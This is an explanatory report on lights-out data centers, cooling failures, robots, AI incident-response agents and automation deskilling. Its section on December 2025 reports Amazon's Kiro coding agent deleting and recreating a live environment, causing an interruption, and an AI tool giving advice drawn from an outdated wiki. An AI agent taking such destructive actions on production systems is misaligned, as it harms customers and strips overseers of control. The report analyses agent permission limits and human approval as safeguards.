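EdgeConneX was an early and unusually large example. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Up the Lights Out Data Center*, an article from around 2015, counts 24 EdgeConneX data centers in the US and Europe, 20 of them without resident staff. The sites were typically 2 to 4 megawatts. Many stored popular video close to viewers so that cable companies didn't have to carry it across their long-distance networks.

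Staff at a remote operations center in Santa Clara, California, monitored the sites through EdgeConneX's EdgeOS software and could control the generators and battery systems over the network. Another company, INOC, provided backup. When a site needed physical work, EdgeConneX called on technicians from a contractor, Salute Mission Critical, which covered all 50 states.

At a remote operations center, an alarm typically begins when a reading crosses a limit. A single power dip can set off alarms from the batteries, the pumps, the cooling units and dozens of rack thermometers, so software has to group them before anyone can tell what happened. Schneider Electric's *Digital Remote Monitoring and Onsite Services’ Impact on Edge Computing* (2023) estimates that power and cooling equipment at edge sites produces about three times as many data points and notifications as ten years earlier. EdgeConneX's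 *EdgeOS Data Center Information Management* advertises alerts that combine related events, and automatic responses to problems that don't require a person. For other problems, an operator checks the trend and compares nearby sensors, then tries a remote fix, such as starting a standby cooling unit or changing a setpoint. If that fails, or if the site has lost its backup unit, the operator sends a technician and guides the repair by phone.

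By 2023, EdgeConneX had more than 60 data centers, with operations centers for North America, South America and Europe. Its *Remote Hands Solution Brief* (2023) promises customers on-site technical help within two hours at any time, and simple help, such as moving a cable, within four hours during business hours. These are targets for customers' requests about their own equipment, not measured response times to cooling alarms. A technician may reach a failed cooling unit sooner, but the targets give a rough idea of how long help can take to arrive.

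EdgeConneX gives no headcount in these descriptions, so the number of sites each person covers is unclear. In its job advertisements, the *Regional Manager, Data Center Operations (Europe Central)* covers all the company's sites in the Netherlands and Belgium, with help from contractors, and a similar manager in the Americas leads emergency maintenance on site. EdgeConneX now has more than 90 data centers in over 20 countries, including campuses of several hundred megawatts, so the old ratio of 20 unstaffed sites out of 24 probably no longer holds.

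### Twenty minutes to overheat, ninety to arrive

Suppose cooling stops at a site that overheats in 20 minutes at full load, and the nearest technician is 90 minutes away. If the technician leaves at once and the repair takes 20 minutes, cooling returns after 110 minutes, which is 90 minutes after the site overheats. Halving the journey wouldn't save the site. Only spare equipment, a remote fix or a reduction in load can protect it.

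Spare equipment works best because it can start without anyone's help, so the technician only has to arrive before the spare fails too. If each cooling unit fails on average once every five years, and failures are independent, the chance that the spare fails during a two-hour wait is about 1 in 22,000. A three-day wait for a part raises the chance to about 1 in 600. A site that relies on spares can therefore tolerate a long drive much better than a slow delivery of parts. But failures aren't always independent, as the chillers in Sydney showed.

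A remote restart can work within minutes if the cause was a software fault or a trip that operators can clear over the network, but time spent trying uses up the ride-through time. If operators cut the load to a fraction $f$ after $d$ minutes, the site lasts until cooling returns only if

$$f \le \frac{20-d}{110-d}$$

This assumes that heat builds up at the site in proportion to load, so each minute at half load uses half a minute of ride-through time.

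| Minutes before the cut | Largest load the site can keep |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 15 | 5% |

The walls and floor would absorb some of the heat over 110 minutes, so a real site might keep a little more of its load running. But idle servers draw a good deal of power, so operators would still have to switch most of them off. After a few minutes of failed restarts, cutting only part of the load gains little. A sensible rule would be to allow one or two restart attempts and then shut down automatically.

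The effect of a shutdown depends on what the site does. If it stores copies of popular videos, another site can serve them, perhaps more slowly. Large companies design some services to survive the sudden loss of a site, and Meta's *Lights Out Systems On* (2026) describes tests of how its systems respond when a data center loses power without warning. A factory that depends on one local site may have no other site to take over.

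Denser equipment leaves even remote operators too little time to respond to a cooling failure. insideHPC's *To the Exurbs and Beyond* (2025) describes modular edge sites from Duos, which offers more than 100 kilowatts per cabinet and monitors its sites around the clock. If those cabinets are liquid-cooled, automatic controls on site have to switch to spare cooling equipment or cut the power.

### What a remote team gains and loses

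The simplest argument for keeping people out of the hall is that they can't then open the wrong breaker or knock a cable loose. An operator can also run the hall to suit the equipment rather than human comfort. DCD notes that cold aisles can now be as warm as 80 °F (27 °C), which saves cooling energy. Like warmer coolant, though, warmer air shortens ride-through time. If the limit is 32 °C, a hall at 27 °C has a margin of only 5 °C, compared with 12 °C for a hall at 20 °C.

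Remote operation also lets a small team build up experience with cooling failures. Suppose each of 20 sites has a cooling failure once every two years, and five people share the shifts at each site. Each person would be on duty for a failure about once in ten years. If five people at a remote operations center share the shifts for all 20 sites, each would deal with about two a year. These numbers are invented, but the difference is large enough that the center's staff would probably diagnose faults better. They wouldn't get more practice at physical work such as turning valves, because a contractor would do it.

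Remote staff also miss what technicians would notice on their rounds. A small leak can go unnoticed for days if no leak detector is in the right place.

Fewer people also know the details of each building. EdgeConneX reduced this problem with a standard design, and one of its executives told a trade publication that a visitor wouldn't notice a difference between its Pittsburgh and Salt Lake City sites. That similarity helps a technician who has never visited a site. But EdgeConneX fitted its equipment into existing buildings, so pipe routes and access presumably still varied. A flaw in a standard design can also appear at every site.

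A regional storm or grid fault strains a remote team most, because the case for pooling staff depends on failures happening at different times. Suppose a storm disables cooling at 30 sites served by six technicians, and each visit takes 90 minutes of travel and an hour of work. Each technician has five sites to visit, so nobody reaches the last sites for 11.5 hours. Other companies may also be calling the same contractors.

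The operations center needs one alarm ranking for its own attention and another for sending technicians, because ranking by severity alone could send them to sites they can't reach in time. If a site is 20 minutes from heat damage and the nearest technician is 90 minutes away, its alarm is the most urgent, and operators should try a remote restart or shut the site down at once. A technician with the same drive can do more good at a site with three hours left, where there is still time to prevent the damage. The center has to revise both rankings as sites warm up.

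These calculations don't show whether unstaffed sites have more outages. That would require comparing outage rates at staffed and unstaffed sites of similar design, preferably with data that includes a few regional events. Data Center Knowledge's *Beyond Lights Out* describes the perception of extra risk as the biggest obstacle to wider use.

### Project Natick

Microsoft tested a more extreme version of the idea, in which nobody could make repairs. In 2018, it sank a sealed capsule of 855 servers off the coast of Scotland for Project Natick and left it there for just over two years. The servers ran in nitrogen, which doesn't react with the equipment. Six of the 855 failed, compared with eight of 135 in a control group at a data center on land, according to Computing. Xataka On's *Microsoft’s Undersea Data Center Has Been a Success* gives the number underwater as 864.

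The six failures in the capsule and eight in the other group correspond to failure rates of 0.7% and 5.9%. If both groups had the same underlying rate, a split of the 14 failures at least this favorable to the capsule would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 times. The result therefore probably reflects a real difference between the two environments.

The experiment can't show which part of the environment mattered, because the capsule differed from the land site in several ways at once. Ben Cutler, who led the project, believed the absence of people was responsible, according to TechRadar's *Goodbye Natick Microsoft has given up on one of its coolest projects*. Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's cloud operations, credited the nitrogen and the seawater's steady temperature. A third group of servers, on land in ordinary air but with nobody allowed in, would have shown how much the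 absence of people mattered.

Natick is also better evidence about servers than about cooling plants. Microsoft could leave six dead servers in place and lose less than 1% of the capsule's capacity. But the failure of a cooling pump that serves the whole site can stop everything, and nobody can replace the pump in a sealed capsule. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, a 2026 paper on computing in space, also deals with a place that people can't easily reach, but it bases its design on repair by robots, with replaceable radiator panels and robots that can rescue other robots.

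Microsoft has since ended Natick. "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world," Walsh said in DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*. She also said the project had worked and Microsoft would apply what it learned elsewhere. Experts interviewed for ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* said Natick had never been a practical option for businesses. The project ended despite its servers' low failure rate, which suggests that reliable servers aren't enough to make a sealed data center worth building.

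### Robots at large sites

Large data centers have begun to use robots, but mostly for transport and inspection. The repair work that gets the most attention is still largely at the trial stage.

TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Wired, says Meta already uses robots to move heavy racks and track inventory at multiple sites. Since June 2025, Meta has also been testing two-armed robots from Watney Robotics on network cables in Altoona, Iowa. These robots work under supervision and are slower than people. In other trials, a Kinova robotic arm restarts servers, and ABB machines reseat components.

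One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* makes the broader claim that such tasks already take up 80% of many workers' days. Neither figure measures what the robots have achieved. The inventory robots struggle with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't handle the dense cabling of NVIDIA's GB300 systems.

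| Project | Stage | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's transport and inventory robots | In use at multiple sites | Moving racks and tracking equipment |
| Novva's robot dogs | In use at a large site in Utah | Checking equipment and looking for heat |
| Meta's repair robots | Trials | Swapping cables, restarting servers and reseating parts |
| Microsoft's two-armed robot | Research experiments | Clearing cables aside and inserting network transceivers |
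| Hyperscale Data's humanoid robots | Announced | Collecting training data and helping to operate a site in Michigan |

Novva's robot dogs are the most relevant to cooling. Jacobs's *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* reports that they patrol with thermal cameras and can warn technicians about overheating power units or failing cooling equipment. This restores some of the routine inspection that a site loses when it has fewer people, but staff on site still have to deal with whatever the robots find. Boston Dynamics, which makes the dogs, charges $175,000 to $300,000 each and says most customers recover the cost within 18 months.

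Microsoft has shown that its robot can complete the transceiver task on real equipment, but not that it can do so all day in a working server hall. Hyperscale Data's plan is at an earlier stage. ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* reports that the company expects to deploy 143 humanoid robots, starting with 30 that would train alongside people in a laboratory.

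None of these five projects involves a robot restarting a chiller or draining a cooling tower. Cables and server parts come in standard shapes and large numbers, so handling them is easier to automate than fixing a stuck valve, which a technician may have to do once in several years. Uptime Institute describes a large site whose managers hope automated maintenance will let them use fewer technicians, but who still expect to need people there day and night to meet their commitments to customers. EdgeConneX, which once ran most of its sites without resident staff, opened a working liquid-cooled data center in Houston in April 2026 to give its employees and partners hands-on training (EdgeConneX, 2026).

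## AI agents in cloud incident response

Most faults in the software on a data center's servers can be fixed remotely, so site reliability engineers (SREs), the software engineers who keep online services running and restore them after failures, usually work from a keyboard. AI agents, here meaning language models that can read monitoring data and operate software tools, can therefore attempt more of an SRE's job than of a chiller restart. AWS and Microsoft both offer agents for SRE work. AWS's agent needs a person's approval for every change, while Microsoft's can also act alone.

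### From the first alert to the review

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop starts failing at 2 a.m. Monitoring software detects that too many requests are failing and pages the engineer on call. The engineer first triages the problem, judging how serious it is and whether the dozens of alerts arriving at once have the same cause. To diagnose it, the engineer compares error logs, measurements and recent changes until one of them explains the failure. If the shop released new code at 1:55, the engineer will probably restore the old version before anyone understands the bug, because mitigation only has to get customers buying again. The team finds and fixes the underlying fault later, in a review.

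In a large incident, an incident commander coordinates the engineers on a conference call. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports on an interview with Venkat Ramakrishnan, president of NeuBird AI, which sells an agent for this role. He says some customers were getting millions of alerts a day, and one sorted incidents in a chat channel with 900 people. Although he has a product to sell, a team plainly can't read millions of alerts. He also complains that engineers on these calls try to prove that their own system isn't to blame instead of looking for the cause.

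The table compares the engineer's steps with the work of AWS DevOps Agent, as described in AWS's *Autonomous incident response* and product overview.

| Step | Engineer | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Receives a page from monitoring software | Starts when an alarm or support ticket arrives |
| Triage | Judges severity and groups related alerts | Links the incident to an open investigation or starts a new one |
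| Diagnosis | Compares logs, measurements and recent changes | Does the same and reports a root cause |
| Mitigation | Reverses a change, restarts a service or adds capacity | Writes a plan, with steps to check the result and undo it |
| Review | Works out how to prevent a repeat | Looks for patterns in past incidents and suggests improvements |

The agent groups incidents by comparing the affected components, their region and the timing, typically looking back 20 minutes. A wrong link could hide a separate fault inside an investigation of something else, so engineers can unlink incidents by hand. If one failure causes another six hours later, however, the agent may open a new investigation, and an engineer has to recognize the connection.

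### Permission to change things

AWS originally advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions, so it could investigate a fault and write a plan but an engineer had to carry it out. That changed on August 25, 2026, when AWS let the agent make changes itself. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, describes how AWS limits them. The customer gives the agent a role, which sets the most it could ever do. For each change, the agent pauses until an operator approves or rejects it, and then gets temporary credentials for that operation alone. If $R$ is the set of operations the role allows, $L$ the set that AWS supports, $O$ what the operator has approved and $G$ what the agent always refuses, the agent can carry out only

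$$(R \cap L \cap O) \setminus G$$

The refused set $G$ includes deleting resources such as servers and databases, and changing the boundaries on the agent's own permissions. An operator can't override these refusals. This matters because AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, the ready-made set of permissions for the role, allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials.

Takayama tested the agent on two faults from a demonstration that AWS supplies. In one, he deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and wrote a plan, but it couldn't restore the rule because the necessary command wasn't on AWS's supported list. The other fault was a missing network route. Takayama approved the agent's plan, the agent added the route, and the application recovered.

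Two attempts, one of them successful, are too few to estimate the agent's success rate. AWS also wrote the test scenarios, so they may be easier than real incidents. A better test would use many faults whose causes the agent's makers hadn't seen, and would score diagnosis and repair separately. In Takayama's firewall test, the agent would have scored well on diagnosis even though the application stayed broken. The test should also count harmful changes, since an agent that fixes nine faults and deletes a database on the tenth may be worse than no agent.

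Microsoft gives customers more freedom with Azure SRE Agent. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure, such as restarting a slow application, and a person with the Administrator role approves or denies it. Some other actions, such as sending emails, don't need this approval. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts immediately and reports what it did. If its account can only read data, it still has to ask an Administrator to authorize the operation.

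Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, and new agents use it by default. But Microsoft lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle particular kinds of incident. A team that assumes the agent's general setting also applies to its plans could unintentionally allow the agent to change a live system.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then turning on Autonomous mode for the kinds that staff consistently approve. This gradual approach is sensible, but a month is short. Even if staff approved 30 changes and none caused trouble, the true rate of harmful changes could be nearly 10% at the 95% confidence level. Consistent approval also doesn't prove that the recommendations were good, since a tired engineer may have stopped reading them.

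Carrying out the AI's advice by hand was too much work for Google's cooling operators. Requiring human approval takes less work in cloud incident response, because a team might approve only a few repairs a day and the agent prepares each one, so the approver only has to read the plan and press a button. The check's reliability still depends on how well the approver understands the plan.

Vendors are already promoting a larger role for agents. In December 2026, AWS introduced AWS Ops Agent as the successor to DevOps Agent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*. At the same conference, NeuBird launched a product that makes its agent the incident commander and brings in people when their judgment is needed. According to Stevens, Ramakrishnan said the product can prepare and roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds,"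 subject to the customer's approvals, and that one large technology company used to take a week over such a rollout. The fastest figure must refer to patches that pass only automatic checks, because nobody can read an approval request in milliseconds. Some of the week was presumably delay, but a slow rollout also gives engineers time to stop a bad patch before it reaches every machine.

### October 2025: an address that disappeared

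The AWS outage of October 19 and 20, 2025, shows what work remains when automation fails in an unplanned way. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, which returns the addresses of load balancers, the machines that spread requests among servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the service has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS uses software to maintain them.

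A program called the Planner writes plans that list which load balancers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Two of them interfered with each other. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

1. Enactor A checked that plan 100 was newer than the plan in use and began applying it, but ran unusually slowly.
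2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and Enactor B applied plan 140 everywhere.
3. Enactor A, relying on its earlier check, replaced plan 140 with plan 100 at DynamoDB's main address.
4. Enactor B's clean-up routine deleted plan 100 because it was so old, which removed every address for the service.

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. The deleted plan was in use, so deleting it left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. Running three copies of the Enactor protected against the failure of one, but an interaction between two working copies caused the outage. If Enactor A had repeated its check immediately before each change, it would have detected that plan 100 was out of date.

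| Pacific time | Hours after the start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | 0 | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 a.m. | 0.8 | Engineers trace the failure to DNS |
| 1:15 a.m. | 1.5 | Temporary fixes have brought back key internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | 2.6 | DynamoDB's DNS records are restored |
| 4:14 a.m. | 4.4 | Engineers begin restarting parts of the server manager |
| 5:28 a.m. | 5.7 | The server manager has recovered |
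| 9:36 a.m. | 9.8 | Engineers turn off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 p.m. | 14.0 | New virtual servers start normally again |
| 2:20 p.m. | 14.5 | AWS's recorded end of the outage |

As in Facebook's outage, the failure took down some of the tools engineers needed for the repair. Customers also couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours. AWS had moved its support center to another region as planned, but a system there returned invalid account data and locked legitimate users out. AWS DevOps Agent now hands difficult incidents to human experts by opening a support case, so a similar failure could cut its customers off from those experts.

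### The repair that had no procedure

Restoring DNS didn't end the outage. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a record called a lease for each physical machine and must renew it every few minutes. Renewals required DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48 p.m. When DynamoDB came back, EC2's server manager tried to set up new leases for all the affected machines, but there were so many that the requests expired before it could finish them, and it put them back in the queue.

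If $Q$ requests are waiting and the manager handles $\mu$ of them per minute, a new request waits for

$$W = \frac{Q}{\mu}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose 60,000 requests are waiting, the manager handles 5,000 a minute and each request expires after 10 minutes. The wait is 12 minutes, so requests expire before the manager reaches them, and the queue never gets shorter. With 20,000 requests, the wait is four minutes and the leases go through. This kind of backlog kept the system from recovering on its own even though the original fault was gone.

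AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, so engineers proceeded carefully. They tried several fixes before limiting incoming work and restarting selected parts of the manager, which cleared the queues. The restarts began 109 minutes after the DNS repair, and all the leases were back 74 minutes later.

The restart then caused more trouble. The network system had a backlog of updates, so new servers came online before their connections worked. Automatic health checks repeatedly marked healthy load balancers as failed and removed them, then put them back when a later check succeeded. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but engineers didn't fix it until 9:36, when they manually turned off the automatic failover.

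AWS advertises that DevOps Agent can cut the time to resolve incidents "from hours to minutes." The timeline suggests that the savings would be smaller in large outages. Engineers needed 50 minutes to find the original cause, about 6% of the total. Even with an instant diagnosis, the recorded outage would have lasted more than 13 hours if the remaining work had taken the same time. That assumption somewhat understates the agent's potential benefit, since fewer leases would have expired if DNS had come back sooner, and an agent might also have found the later faults faster. But a diagnosis doesn't provide a safe way to restart thousands of machines, and an agent that relied on written procedures would have had none for the jammed server manager.

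The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* criticizes AWS's summary for not explaining why the repair took so long. It also notes The Register's claim that engineers who knew the systems thoroughly had left the company and that their knowledge was missed. The claim is plausible for a failure without a procedure, because people who had built the server manager might have recognized the jam sooner. But the long repair isn't evidence for the claim, since a novel fault could also have taken experienced engineers hours.

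Afterwards, AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. AWS doesn't explain how it kept the DNS records up to date in the meantime. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, and to test the server manager's recovery regularly.

### December 2025: the Kiro dispute

The Financial Times reported in early 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that one of Amazon's AI tools had caused an AWS interruption. According to summaries of the report in GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* and The Decoder, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment," and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called the outages involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable,"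 because engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening.

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, a role with misconfigured access permissions, not AI. It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, located in mainland China according to GeekWire. No customer contacted the company about it.

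| | Financial Times, as reported elsewhere | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | A misconfigured role |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Second incident | Involved Amazon Q Developer, another AI tool | Took place outside AWS |

The two explanations are compatible, because the misconfigured role would explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment and Kiro's choice would explain why it did. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro made the change. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but the choice of tool is still relevant, because an engineer trying to fix a small problem in a live system might well have hesitated before deleting the whole system.

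After the incident, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. This adds a second person's check before the kind of change that, according to the newspaper's sources, an agent made without intervention. The rule that AWS DevOps Agent may not delete resources, published the following August, would also block an action like Kiro's, though AWS hasn't linked the rule to the December incident.

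Amazon called the claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false," but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial may therefore be correct about AWS.

A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's retail site. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents," according to Fortune (2026). CNBC reported that the reference was deleted before staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to user error and to systems that let the error spread too far.

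This incident is small, but it is the more troubling one for anyone who relies on human approval, because an engineer carried out the change. To catch the mistake, the engineer would have needed to know that the wiki was out of date or understand the system well enough to see that the advice was wrong.

### What junior engineers would stop practicing

New engineers learn how a service works by handling routine incidents. By repeatedly tracing slow pages to a full disk, an expired certificate or a bad release, they learn which systems depend on one another and what normal measurements look like. If an agent investigates every alert first, they lose much of that practice.

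AI agents could leave junior engineers with almost no incidents to handle. If ten engineers share 200 incidents a year and an agent resolves 90% of them, each engineer's share falls from 20 to two, and those two are the ones the agent couldn't solve. Junior engineers are the least prepared for such cases, so a team may assign those cases to senior staff. Approval rules could have the same effect. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the agent drafts the fix and a manager approves it, with no junior engineer involved.

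Agents could help new engineers learn. AWS DevOps Agent records its findings, the data it examined and a timeline of events, so a new engineer could review an investigation and ask questions about it in ordinary language. A senior engineer who fixes a fault alone at 3 a.m. often leaves a much less complete record. Agents can also bring expertise to companies that have little of it. Ramakrishnan argues that customers "cannot hire at scale" as their systems grow. Without an agent, a team that has no database expert may face a longer outage.

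Reading an explanation doesn't mean a junior engineer could produce one, though, because someone given a finished diagnosis doesn't have to choose which log to open or give up a theory that turns out to be wrong. The agent also depends on what the company's engineers have written down, including the runbooks that AWS lets customers give it, which list the steps for handling known faults. If staff stop using those runbooks themselves, they may not notice when the steps go out of date, and the retail incident shows what outdated instructions can lead to.

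These incidents are weak evidence that AI has already made software engineers less skilled. The Register's claim about the October outage concerns people who left, and the engineer who trusted the wiki might have made the same mistake by reading it directly. To measure this, a company could randomly assign junior engineers to two groups. One group would work on routine incidents before seeing the agent's answer, while the other would let the agent handle them and read its report. After some months, the company could compare how well the two groups diagnose new faults without help.

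The first arrangement would also be a practical way to train junior staff, who could write down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's and then explain any difference to the person who approves the fix. This would slow some repairs, so a team would probably reserve it for minor incidents and let the agent start at once on serious ones.

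## Whether people who only supervise can still take over

The worry that AI agents will leave junior software engineers with too little practice is a new case of an old problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automation takes away the easy parts of an operator's job and makes the hard parts harder. Nearly 30 years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies to identify where the problem persisted.

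### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they can specify exactly. Operators do the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Takeovers tend to happen when something is wrong with the plant, so they require unusual actions and more skill than normal operation. Operators used to build that skill through routine work that is now automated. Staff at a plant with frequent alarms at least get practice responding to them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

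Watching for failures is difficult too. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Facilities therefore need alarms to detect failures, and someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. An operator also can't check the computer's decisions one by one if the computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can.

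Her argument covers four separate losses:

| Loss | How it happens | Example in a cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Manual skill | Timing and touch fade without use | Opening a valve too far, so that the water temperature swings |
| Diagnostic skill | Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades or never forms | Starting more chillers when the cooling towers are the bottleneck |
| Awareness of the plant's present state | Someone who isn't controlling the plant hasn't been following it | Not knowing which chillers were running before the fault |
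| Newcomers' chance to learn | Beginners never do the task themselves | Never having seen a chiller restarted |

These losses develop at different speeds. Even a skilled operator can lack awareness on the first day of automation. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over immediately doesn't have that time. Manual and diagnostic skills fade more slowly, and the effect on newcomers may not show until experienced staff retire. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

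The losses can also make each other worse. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. An operator who is out of practice may then not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own attempts to correct it.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two ever practiced without either the autopilot or the flight director, which shows a pilot how to steer.

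The pilots could still fly by hand. On arrival at the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from 10% of their assigned altitudes without the autopilot and from 2% with it, a difference that chance could explain. One of the worst results came when they mixed manual and automatic control. When pilots had to abandon a landing, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds while steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 6% with the autopilot and flight director off. A cooling operator who overrides one setpoint while the BMS controls everything else is in a similar position, and may have trouble predicting how the BMS will react.

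The pilots did much worse at the reasoning that goes with manual flight. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. When an altimeter began giving false readings, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, which were working, and all five left their assigned altitude. In another test, where every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practiced dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest.

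Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so the weak results may partly reflect things the pilots had never done well. But they also describe a 1971 experiment that had a baseline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' manual skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognize abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. The two studies suggest that Bainbridge was right about diagnosis but too pessimistic about manual skill, at least for people who learned it thoroughly.

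This distinction matters for cooling because restarting a chiller depends mostly on judgment rather than hand skill. Turning a valve or pressing a reset button is easy. Knowing what to check, what to do next and which reading to distrust is harder, and closer to the tasks the pilots did badly. The altimeter test closely resembles a stuck water-temperature sensor, where the correct information is available but someone has to look for it.

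Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots can keep their reasoning skills by closely following what the automation does. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlation could also mean that weaker navigators are less attentive in general. If the researchers are right, a cooling operator who works out why the AI chose each setting would keep more skill than one who only waits for alarms.

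### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Evidence from medicine comes closer to a before-and-after test. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel. After the introduction, the AI was on or off depending on the date, and the researchers looked only at examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). AI exposure was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

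Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and less careful. The real increase was probably larger, because Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the AI arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, adds seasonal changes and a different mix of patients as possible explanations, and cites no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill this way.

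If AI did cause the drop, it is unlikely that the doctors lost their skill in three months, since they had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. They could instead have come to expect a prompt, which changed how they looked at the screen.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happened once the AI was gone. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so the percentages in the table aren't directly comparable between countries.

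| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill, and suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is removed. But their confidence interval for experienced doctors extends to a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

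The results for less experienced doctors are more relevant to whether newcomers can learn. These doctors found more polyps with the AI, but when they later worked without it, they did no better than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

In both studies, people kept doing the task themselves while software pointed things out to them. The data center equivalent is closer to a monitoring tool that flags early signs of trouble than to an AI that chooses setpoints. The Polish result is therefore a reason to be cautious about read-only systems such as Phaidra's Prism. Technicians may inspect pumps less carefully on their rounds if they expect the software to detect a failing one.

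### Experiments in control rooms

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation improved performance while it worked, but people did worse when it failed and were less aware of what the system was doing. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize this result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* and call it the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

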